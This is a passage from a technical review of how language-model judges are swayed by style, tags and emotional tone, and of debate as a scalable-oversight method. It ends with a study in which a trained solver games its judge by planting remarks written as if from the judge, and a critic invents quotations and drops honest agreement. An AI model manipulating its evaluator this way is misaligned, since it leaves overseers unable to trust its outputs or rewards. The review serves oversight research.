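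A tester also needs to know how many verdicts change by chance. Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and measured the share of verdicts that changed. They subtracted that share from the share that changed when they added the feature, and called the difference the excess. For example, Qwen3.8-27B changed 10% of its verdicts when well-known model names replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", but it also changed 9% when the prompt stayed the same, so the excess was one point.

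A model asked to make a rationale sound more confident may drop a qualification, which changes the claim as well as the tone, so someone has to check that both versions give the same reasons. A plain paraphrase of the original is a useful control because it shows how many verdicts change from rewording alone.

### A plain truth against an emphatic falsehood

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested judges on opposing arguments, so their setup is the closest to a debate classifier. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone. A second copy, instructed to admit no doubt, defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally. A third copy read both arguments in random order and chose the answer it thought correct.

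One question was whether sharks can get cancer. They can, but the emphatic side answered "Absolutely not" and claimed that sharks have a unique immune system. Agarwal and Khanna repeated the test with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and with limits of 30 to 300 words, always the same for both sides.

The simplest result is the override rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna wanted confident mistakes to count for more, so they also weighted each verdict by a confidence *c*:

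weighted override rate = (sum of *c* over the wrong verdicts) / (sum of *c* over all verdicts).

To get *c*, they multiplied two numbers. One is the confidence that the judge states on a scale of 1 to 5, divided by 5. The other is the probability behind its preferred answer, calculated from the tokens "A" and "B" and therefore between 0.5 and 1. Here is an invented example with three questions:

| Question | Verdict | Stated confidence | Token probability | *c* |
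|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 5 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Wrong | 4 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 3 | Right | 2 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The plain override rate is 1/3, or 0.33. The weighted rate is 0.72 / 1.86, or 0.39, because the judge had fairly high confidence in its wrong answer. If it had been wrong on question 3 instead of question 2, the plain rate would still be 0.33 but the weighted rate would be 0.13.

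The weighted rate compares a judge's confidence in its mistakes with its confidence in its other verdicts. It does not measure general overconfidence, because halving every *c* leaves it unchanged.

For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when the limit was 90 to 120 words. With longer limits, Mistral 7B became easier to mislead again, while Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, stayed fairly steady. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers give the judge too little detail to recognize the truth, and that very long ones give the emphatic side more room for emotional appeals. These results modestly support a limit of around 100 words. They don't show that judges prefer the longer of two rationales, because the limit rose for both sides together.

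A more serious limitation is that the false answer was always the emphatic one, so the test cannot separate the effect of tone from that of falsehood. In the notation above, Agarwal and Khanna measured only *q* − *s*. A judge can fail because emphasis sways it (a large *s*) or because it would choose the misconception even without the emphasis (a negative *q*).

Another of their questions asks for the Spanish football club whose name begins with "Real", which plays in white and black and was a founder of the national league. The correct answer is Real Union, and the emphatic rationale supported Real Madrid. A small model might well answer Real Madrid without being given any rationale. Three more conditions would separate the effect of emphasis from the model's existing preference. These are the question with no rationales, two neutral rationales, and an emphatic rationale for the correct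 answer against a neutral one for the wrong answer.

### Tags, padding and tone on equivalent texts

If two texts are about equally good, a consistent preference for the one with an added feature is easier to attribute to that feature. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) used this approach. One language model wrote 1,000 pairs of summaries, with both summaries in a pair covering the same document. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then compared the summaries, first without tags and then with one tagged "LLM" and the other "TradML", for traditional machine learning. The "TradML" tag was false, since the same model had written both summaries.

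Mistral 7B chose the first summary in 550 of the 1,000 pairs when the summaries had no tags, and in all 1,000 when the first summary was tagged "LLM".

Tapwal and colleagues also tried padding one summary with redundant text and rewriting one in a more assertive tone. They ran every test with three prompts. The first asked for a direct verdict and a short explanation. The second asked the judge to go through four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) and give reasons. The third made the judge write notes on each criterion, with quoted evidence, and then score from those notes alone. The table shows how many percentage points the altered summary's share of verdicts rose, as a range over the five judges.

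| Change to one summary | Direct verdict | Reasons by criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "LLM" | 29–51 | 55–71 | 0–1 |
| Padded | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| More assertive | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

Asking for reasons appears to have made the judges easier to sway, but part of the difference in the tags' effect comes from the judges' starting points. Without tags, the judges that gave reasons declared a tie in 71–84% of pairs, which left many ties that could become preferences. The direct judges never declared a tie and already favored the first summary about half the time, so that rate could rise by only about 50 points. With tags, the direct judges chose the "LLM" summary in 75–100% of pairs and the judges that gave reasons chose it in 66–92%, so giving reasons did not lead to a more extreme result.

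The printed prompt for the second method also puts the verdict before the explanation, so the written reasons may have come too late to influence it.

The judges may not have been responding to the word "LLM" either. When the researchers swapped the tags, the direct judges still chose the first summary in 75–100% of pairs. If they had been following the word, most should have switched to the second. Perhaps any tag made these small models default to the first option. The experiment does show that a tag irrelevant to the text can change many verdicts.

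The experiment on summaries used tags that name a supposed writer, so it does not directly test rationales that state their own label. Its results still suggest that neutral names and a ban on stating the label are sensible precautions, at least with small judges. A designer can measure the effect by showing the judge each pair of rationales once with real labels and once with neutral names, then counting how many verdicts move toward each label.

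Tags can also affect a verdict after a judge has given it. In one test, judges gave a verdict with the swapped tags and then received the original ones. Direct judges and judges that gave reasons changed 75–85% of their verdicts, while judges that collected evidence first changed 5–22%.

Larger and newer models seem less affected by tags. Lukassen and colleagues labelled the worse answer with the name of a strong current model and the better answer with the name of an old, weak one. The excess was one or two points for four of the five 2026 judges and six points for the fifth, Claude Haiku 5.5.

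### Length, citations, tone and jargon

The two broadest recent suites of bias tests use chatbot answers. In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2025), Ye, Wang and colleagues defined twelve biases and had a language model alter answers to provoke them. In their October 2026 suite, Lukassen and colleagues reused those tests, added versions with padding and citations on the better answer, and included two of the older judges for comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent.

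| Feature added | Judge | Neither answer | Worse answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 | 47 | 65 |
| Invented citation | GPT-4o | 62 | 75 | 48 |
| Invented citation | Five 2026 models (median) | 67 | 89 | 31 |
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 | 72 | 95 |
| Padding | GPT-4o | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Padding | Five 2026 models (median) | 97 | 98 | 85 |
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 82 | 71 |
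| Emotional tone | GPT-4o | 99 | 99 | 38 |
| Emotional tone | Five 2026 models (median) | 97 | 99 | 30 |

Adding citations or padding to an argument made GPT-3.5 Turbo more likely to choose it, as the older literature on judges would predict, but makes the 2026 models less likely to do so. With a current judge, the greater danger is therefore that a true argument loses because it is padded. A designer who still assumes that judges favor longer arguments might overlook this, letting the debaters write freely and worrying only about padded false arguments.

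Emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone reduced the median accuracy of the 2026 judges from 97% to 30%. An angry tone lowered accuracy the most and a cheerful tone the least.

In the tests of tone and padding, both answers reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite probably made it less clear, so the judge may have had a fair reason to prefer the other. The citations were invented, and some were absurd. One credited Nelson Mandela with saying that the last step in a bird's growth is leaving its nest. A judge that distrusts an answer with such a source is arguably right to do so. Real citations would be a better test, especially for debates where debaters must cite evidence.

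The suite from March 2026 includes a test for jargon. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this bias concreteness, meaning a preference for answers with specific numbers and complex terminology. They started with pairs of chatbot answers that people had ranked, then had a model add the feature to each worse answer and remove it from each better one. The table shows the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong.

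| Judge | Length | Citations | Assertive tone | Numbers and jargon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 45.5 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.2 | 20.9 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2 | 62.5 | 68.4 | 68.6 |

Jargon misled GPT-3.5 Turbo on nearly half of the pairs it had judged correctly, but hardly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Kimi K2. Prometheus did worst on three of the four features, even though it was trained specifically for judging. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the stronger judges' low figures are probably a better guide to current models than the weaker judges' high ones.

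Zhou and colleagues placed these features only on the worse answer, so their table cannot show whether a judge dislikes jargon. The table also counts changes in only one direction. Across all twelve biases in the suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. Chance could explain some of the changes in both directions, and a dislike of some features could also explain some. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much stronger evidence that the features made it favor the worse answer.

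### From chatbot answers to opposing rationales

In this section, only Agarwal and Khanna had a judge choose between arguments for a true and a false answer. Tapwal and colleagues used summaries, and the other tests used chatbot answers. The difference matters most for tone, which is part of a chatbot answer's quality but doesn't affect whether a rationale is right.

The size of the effects may therefore change a good deal. A judge comparing two correct answers has little to go on except their presentation, whereas a false rationale often has a weakness in its evidence that the judge can find. Style should matter less than it did in the October tests when the evidence clearly favors one side, but it could matter just as much on a borderline post.

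Some of the findings should carry over better. A judge that changes its verdict because of an irrelevant tag has a weakness in how it compares texts, whatever the texts are for. The reversal between GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2026 models also shows that the direction of a bias can change between generations of models, so a designer should measure it again after changing the judge.

The October suite's results also suggest that uncertain verdicts are easier to flip. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. These models would suit a classifier with two fixed labels, and at the median they cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models. In most tests, the added feature flipped 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6 but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, emotional tone and citations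 on the better answer also flipped many confident verdicts, and sending only the uncertain cases to a moderator would miss those errors.

### Preference for the judge's own family

A judge may favor text written by the same model or a related one. This is harder to test because changing which model wrote a rationale changes the whole text. Ye and colleagues found pairwise comparison difficult to apply here and had judges score single answers instead. Lukassen and colleagues left the test out because typed decision models write no answers of their own. So neither suite tests for this preference when a judge chooses between two texts, such as two rationales. The high scores that GPT-4 gave ChatGPT's explanations in the meme study suggest such a preference, but they also come from ratings of single texts.

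In a debate, the preference does the most harm when the debaters come from different model families and each debater never changes the label it argues for. A judge from the same family as one debater may then favor that debater's label on every item.

A fair test of self-preference needs two writers and two judges. Models from families X and Y each write a rationale for both labels, and the tester pairs X's case for each label with Y's case for the other. In an invented example, the judge from family X picks X's rationale in 60% of the pairs and the judge from family Y picks it in 52%. Both judges prefer X's writing, perhaps because it is better. Quality cannot explain the eight-point gap between them, which suggests that at least one judge favors its own family. A tester who used only the judge from family X might have attributed all ten points above an even split to self-preference.

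### When judges discuss the verdict

Some systems have the judge debate its verdict with another model to try to catch such mistakes. Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested this on chatbot answers in *Judging with Many Minds* (2025). A judge scored two answers, a critic challenged the scores, and the judge could then revise them. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree.

The discussion made the judges less consistent. When the researchers padded one answer, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept its original verdict in 73.6% of pairs judging alone, 65.4% after one round with a copy of itself as critic, and 65.8% after three rounds. GPT-4o-mini fell from 71.6% to 63.7% after one round. Consistency also fell when the researchers reordered the answers or claimed that most people preferred one of them.

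Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but their consistency rate counts every changed verdict, including those that changed by chance. A critic that looks for reasons to disagree could easily make verdicts less stable even when the prompt stays the same. Subtracting the changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated, as in the October suite, would show how much of the drop in consistency is bias.

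A meta-judge, a model that reads several independent judgments, gave better results. Bias stayed at about the level of a single judge when the meta-judge picked the best judgment, and fell when it wrote a new one. These findings don't apply directly to a classifier in which two debaters argue and a silent judge decides, but they are a reason to test the combination before adding a critic to such a judge.

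### What reduces the effect of style

Style can still affect a judge that has been told to ignore it. Every judge in the October suite was told not to let the length of the answers influence it, yet the accuracy of the 2026 language models still fell by 12 points when the better answer was padded. Lukassen and colleagues did not test a prompt without this instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat.

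Having the judge collect evidence first was the most effective prompt change. In Tapwal and colleagues' small judges, it reduced the effect of tags, padding and assertive tone to two points or less. But those judges called 82–94% of the untagged pairs ties, which was the right answer for nearly identical summaries. A classifier that has to choose a label can't call a tie, and the experiment does not show how the method performs when one side is right. The method would still be easy to try on the forum. The judge would first list the words in the post that support or contradict each rationale, and then decide from that list.

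Zhou and colleagues made Qwen2.5 7B less susceptible to bias by training it on pairs in which the worse answer carried a misleading feature. The share of correct verdicts it lost across all twelve biases fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without those pairs reduced it only to 20.7%. Accuracy on unaltered pairs hardly changed, going from 71.8% to 72.1%.

On the altered pairs, however, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 77.4%, so the trained judge did better with the misleading features than without them. It had probably learned to treat them as signs of a worse answer. This would have looked like robustness, because the stylistic features appeared on the worse side in both training and testing. In a debate, it could make the judge reject a true rationale for being long or technical. Both training and test pairs should have each feature on the better and worse sides equally often.

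Ma and colleagues added another agent to the setup in which a model discussed its verdict with a critic. They had changed how this agent handles positions internally to remove position bias. Adding it made debates more consistent as the rounds went on, but it helped a meta-judge little.

A designer can also remove much of the difference in style by having one model write both rationales under the same instructions on tone and length. Rewriting both finished rationales in the same plain style would remove more of it, but the rewriting model could drop a reason or weaken one side's case. The tests described above do not measure the effect of either precaution, so the forum would have to check both on its own posts.

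## Debates about questions with known answers

Even a judge that ignores style benefits from two rationales only if they contain something it hasn't already taken into account. Researchers can measure this benefit on reading questions, programming problems and puzzles because they can check the answers. Whether a debate raises accuracy there depends largely on what information the debaters have that the judge lacks.

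### What a pair of rationales can add

Bayes' rule describes how a judge should change its mind. It works with odds, where a probability of 0.2 becomes 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. For the label "advertising":

odds after reading = odds before reading × *P*(*R* | advertising, *K*) / *P*(*R* | not advertising, *K*)

*R* is the pair of rationales, and *K* is everything the judge already knows, including the post itself. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the debaters are to write these rationales if the post is an advertisement than if it isn't.

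Suppose the tomato post counts as advertising only if the member earns money from the drip kits, and the post alone makes that 20% likely. Debaters that see only the post and know no more than the judge will write the same arguments whether or not the member earns money. Those arguments therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 0.25 however good the arguments are.

Now let the debaters search the member's other posts. Suppose 60% of advertisers have pasted the same text into other threads, and 5% of ordinary members have. If a debater quotes a repeat, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. The odds rise to 3, a probability of 0.75. If the debater searches and finds no repeat to quote, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42, and the probability falls to about 0.10. But a debater that invents a repeat whenever it can't find one will quote a repeat for every post, which brings the ratio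 back to 1. (These figures are invented.)

Bayes' rule assumes that a judge has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows, but no real judge has. For example, few people can see at a glance whether 8,051 is prime. If a debater writes "83 × 97", the judge can check one multiplication instead of doing a long search, even though the answer follows from the number itself and so adds no information in the strict sense. Rationales written from the post alone can help in the same way, by pointing to a detail the judge overlooked.

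Debaters' training may also give them information the judge lacks, for example about religious references in memes, but the judge may be unable to check it.

### When only the debaters have the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked questions about science-fiction stories of several thousand words and hid the stories from the judge. The judge saw each question with two answers, one correct and one wrong but tempting. Each debater had the story and defended one answer in three speeches of up to 150 words. Debaters could quote the story, and software checked each quotation against the text and marked it as verified or unverified.

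The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each speech, the model wrote 16 versions, and a second prompt picked the most persuasive. With a language model as judge, accuracy was as follows:

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only (direct baseline) | 48% |
| One side's case (consultancy) | 54% |
| Both sides' cases (debate) | 76% |
| The whole story | 92.5% |

Without the story, the judge was guessing. Consultancy helped little because half the consultants defended the wrong answer, so a judge that believed all of them would score 50%. These figures come from only 47 questions, but on a set of 400, debate still closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story.

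Much of the benefit came from the quotations. When debaters could argue but not quote, accuracy fell because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was higher when they could only quote than when they could both quote and argue, so free argument helped the false side more than the true one in this task. Khan and colleagues kept free argument because it makes debates more natural to read. They expect useful debates to need evidence that the judge can verify.

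#### More persuasive debaters

A forum might worry that better debaters would simply be better at misleading the judge. To test this, Khan and colleagues ranked 20 debaters with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Suppose a debater's rating is *d* points higher when it defends the correct answer than when it defends the wrong one. If two copies of it debate each other, the rating formula gives the judge's odds of being right as

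10^(*d* / 400).

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a *d* of about 200. If both sides became equally more persuasive, *d* and the judge's accuracy would not change. In the experiment, *d* was larger for the more persuasive debaters, so the judge was right more often. The opposite happened in consultancy, because the models already argued well for correct answers and selecting the most persuasive speeches mainly improved the case for wrong ones.

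The debate results may partly reflect the models' training for honesty. Debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, and Khan and colleagues chose tempting wrong answers partly to prevent this. A model that readily argues for wrong answers might narrow the gap.

#### Biases of the judges

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their model judges:

- **Length.** In a tournament, GPT-4-Turbo as judge gave debaters higher ratings when they aimed for 200 or 300 words than for 100. Longer speeches can also hold more evidence, so ratings alone don't prove that length itself won. The researchers rejected speeches outside 70 to 150 words to limit the effect. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested with padded answers leaned the other way.
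- **Position.** Exchanging the two answers could reverse a verdict, especially with GPT-3.5-Turbo.
- **Overconfidence.** The probabilities behind GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were consistently higher than its accuracy. It sometimes reversed a verdict after a swap and was over 98% confident both times.
- **Credulity.** Judges sometimes believed unverified quotations after the prompt had told them not to.

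The judges' confidence was still somewhat informative. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts above a given confidence, debate was more accurate than consultancy at every cutoff. In consultancy, even the most confident verdicts were often wrong.

### When the judge sees the same material

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. In three tasks, only the debaters could read an article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides.

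When the article was hidden from them, three of the four judges did better after a debate than with the question alone. But every judge, even the weakest, did best when it could read the article. A designer who has the evidence should therefore give it to the judge instead of relying on debaters to pass it on.

When everyone shared the same text, the benefit mostly disappeared:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering directly |
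|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

These results fit the information argument. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro could give it no new information, and half of what it read defended a wrong answer. The debaters could give Gemma 7B much more new information, but it was probably too weak to tell good arguments from bad ones. Debate helped the two judges of intermediate strength little or not at all, and Kenton and colleagues consider these two the best guide to how well a weak judge could do. Results for newer judges also vary. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates without hidden evidence raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about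 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases in which the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. On the shared-text tasks, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge could score 84% by always agreeing. Judges agreed most of the time, even when the consultant was wrong. When an opponent challenged the model's choice, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones.

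Telling the judge to reason before giving its verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning displaced the debaters' better reasoning. The instruction to reason first, which helped Claude Sonnet 4 in Soumik's tests, is therefore worth testing again with debaters much stronger than the judge.

### A critic that may agree

The strongest recent results in favor of debate come from a different design. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. A copy of the same model, the critic, then endorsed or disputed the solution and gave reasons, so neither had to defend a position it had judged false. A weaker judge used the problem, the solution and the critic's reasons to decide whether the solution was correct.

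The problems were 976 programming tasks, where a solution had to pass hidden tests, and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where it had to match a hidden grid exactly. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics and compared four versions of what the judge reads. The scores are macro-F1, in percent.

| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | Solution and proposer's defense | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
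|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
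| Math | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues count five gains out of eight by comparing the full debate with the proposer's defense. For a classifier, the "solution only" column is the more relevant baseline, since it shows how the judge does without help. Against that baseline, gpt-oss gained nothing on mathematics, because the proposer's defense had lowered its score and the critic only brought it back up. Four clear gains remain, all with the more capable pairs of models.

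The extra computation doesn't explain the gains on code. When a second proposer independently solved each problem and defended its own answer, the larger Qwen judge improved by a statistically insignificant two points, and the smaller one got almost six points worse.

#### Fewer wrong solutions accepted

Compared with the proposer's defense, debate mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong solutions. The table gives each type of error as a percentage of all problems.

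| Judge | Error | Solution only | Proposer's defense | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | Wrong solution accepted | 17.0 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| | Right solution rejected | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | Wrong solution accepted | 13.3 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| | Right solution rejected | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | Wrong solution accepted | 16.0 | 27.7 | 18.5 |
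| | Right solution rejected | 21.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Judges' rate of accepting wrong solutions was 7 to 10 points lower after the full debate than after the proposer's defense alone. On the puzzles, part of this drop only reversed the effect of the defense, which had made judges more likely to accept any solution, right or wrong. Opus 4.5 accepted slightly more wrong solutions after a debate than when it saw the solution alone, but it improved overall because it stopped rejecting right ones.

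One programming task asked for a tree, a branching diagram, with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its branches. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. When the judge saw only the program, it reran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic gave a formula for the smallest possible total. The judge worked through the formula, tested the case of three nodes and a total of 3, found that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

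#### Why some judges gained nothing

The critic's choice to agree or object is itself evidence. In the code debates with the larger Qwen models, the critic objected to about 73% of wrong programs and 5% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 15. The gpt-oss critic objected to 47% and 4%, a ratio of about 10, yet its judge gained nothing from the objections. That judge could already detect wrong programs about as well as the critic, so the objections mostly duplicated information it had. Bayes' rule requires the ratio to be calculated given *K*, and for this judge that ratio must have been much closer to 1.

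Elasky and colleagues therefore propose that debate helps under two conditions:

- The critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them.

They measured the second condition by having Claude Opus read a sample of correct verdicts and mark whether the judge had done its own checking. The judges that gained from debate on code and puzzles had done so in 91–100% of these verdicts after a full debate. gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% after hearing only the proposer's defense, but in 31% after a debate. In one case that gpt-oss-20B got wrong, the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for zero, which didn't exist, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

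In each of the original five pairings, either both conditions held or neither did, so the experiment cannot show which one matters more. The researchers did not compare the Claude ratings with human ones.

Their later results cast doubt on how much checking even the successful judges did. For the code debates, they compared the judge's recall when the critic was right and when it was wrong, without specifying which class the recall refers to:

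| Critic / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which are also hard for the judge, so some drop is to be expected. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge was probably often "just rubber stamping" the critic. This is compatible with the high checking rates, because those came only from correct verdicts.

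If the judge mostly follows the critic, a classifier may not need the judge. On code, the larger Qwen critic was right about 89% of the time on its own, and the judge was right about 88% of the time after the debate. On the puzzles, the judges were one to three points more accurate than their critics. Oversight researchers keep the weaker judge because they assume the stronger model might not be trustworthy. Forum operators who trust the stronger model could ask it for the label directly.

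#### Rebuttals

After the critic's opening, the proposer and the critic each spoke in two more rounds. For the three pairings that gained on code and puzzles, these speeches left the judge's verdict unchanged on 94–99% of problems, and macro-F1 did not measurably change. The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, changed its verdict more often. On code, the extra speeches turned 104 of its 988 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but did not make it more accurate overall.

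In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. The same year, Khan and colleagues got their best results with model judges after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became clearly less accurate with more rounds. Leaving out the rebuttals also cuts the cost by at least half. With the Claude models, a puzzle cost about $0.76 with only the critic's opening and $1.55 with a full debate.

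#### Telling the judge to be skeptical

Under its original instructions for code, the judge had to trace the program itself, treat the proposer's defense as biased, and reject a program only after finding a specific input that made it fail. If in doubt, it was to lean toward "correct".

When Elasky and colleagues read debates in which the judge had overruled a proposer and a critic who were both right, they found that it had invented errors. In one case, it claimed that a line of code would overwrite the end of a list, although the line above prevented exactly that. The demand for a failing input may have encouraged the judge to make one up. They removed these instructions and ran the judges again, with these macro-F1 scores:

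| Judge and material | Skeptical instructions | Simpler instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, solution only | 66.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, proposer's defense | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, critic's opening | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, full debate | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B, solution only | 79.2 | 72.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, proposer's defense | 77.7 | 75.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B, critic's opening | 76.9 | 70.7 |
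| gpt-oss-20B, full debate | 78.7 | 73.2 |

The skeptical instructions had made the Qwen judge perform worse when it read the proposer's defense without a critic. Removing them cut debate's lead over the defense alone from 14 points to 7, so about half of the original gain came from a poor baseline prompt. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because the software could read only 87% of its debate verdicts, down from over 99%.

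A stronger judge reduced the gain further. With Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the same model as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points under the skeptical instructions and 1.9 under the simpler ones, which could be chance. The gain shrank because the baseline rose, while debate scores hardly changed in any of these Qwen tests.

#### Does macro-F1 favor debate?

A commenter on the researchers' post objected to their use of macro-F1. Judges accept more solutions after hearing only the proposer, and macro-F1 penalizes a judge that gives the same answer most of the time, even if its verdicts are no more random than another judge's.

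The effect is real. If a share *π* of solutions is correct and a judge accepts a share *p* of them at random, its two F1 scores are

2*πp* / (*π* + *p*) for "correct" and 2(1 − *π*)(1 − *p*) / (2 − *π* − *p*) for "incorrect".

When half of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts half at random and one that accepts 90% at random are both right half the time, but the first has a macro-F1 of 0.50 and the second about 0.40. The commenter gave 0.18 for the second judge, which overstates the problem.

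Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating this effect for the larger Qwen models on code. There, 73.7% of the solutions were correct, and the judge accepted 79.0% after a debate and 86.4% after the proposer's defense. Judges that accepted solutions at random at these rates would score 0.498 and 0.487. The metric's bias toward balance therefore accounts for about one point of the 14-point gain.

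They also used Youden's *J*, which rescales balanced accuracy so that a random judge scores 0 on average, whatever share of solutions it accepts. The gains in *J* were significant for the same five pairings. Ordinary accuracy also rose for these five, by 11 points for each puzzle judge, 8 for Qwen on code, 5 for gpt-oss on mathematics and 2.5 for Qwen on mathematics. The reply addresses the objection about the metric, but all these gains are still measured against the proposer's defense.

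The commenter also objected that when the critic is free to agree, nobody has to argue for the false side, so the method becomes a grader with an assistant. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial.

### Training debaters to win

The debaters described so far were only prompted. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to persuade a judge and tracked whether the judge could still tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. One copy of the model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and another criticized the solutions. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. Both rewards were calculated without the correct answers.

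To measure the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The invented judge that caught 70 of the forum's 100 advertisements would score 0.49.

Without a critic, the solver learned to get the judge's approval instead of solving the problems. Well before the halfway point of training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks written as if they came from the judge or the critic. The correlation between the judge's assessments and the truth fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell too. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

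The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. One prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it received no reward for agreeing and had almost stopped doing so by the end of training. With a weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solver and put its accusations in capitals. A rebuttal by the solver helped in this setting, unlike with untrained debaters.

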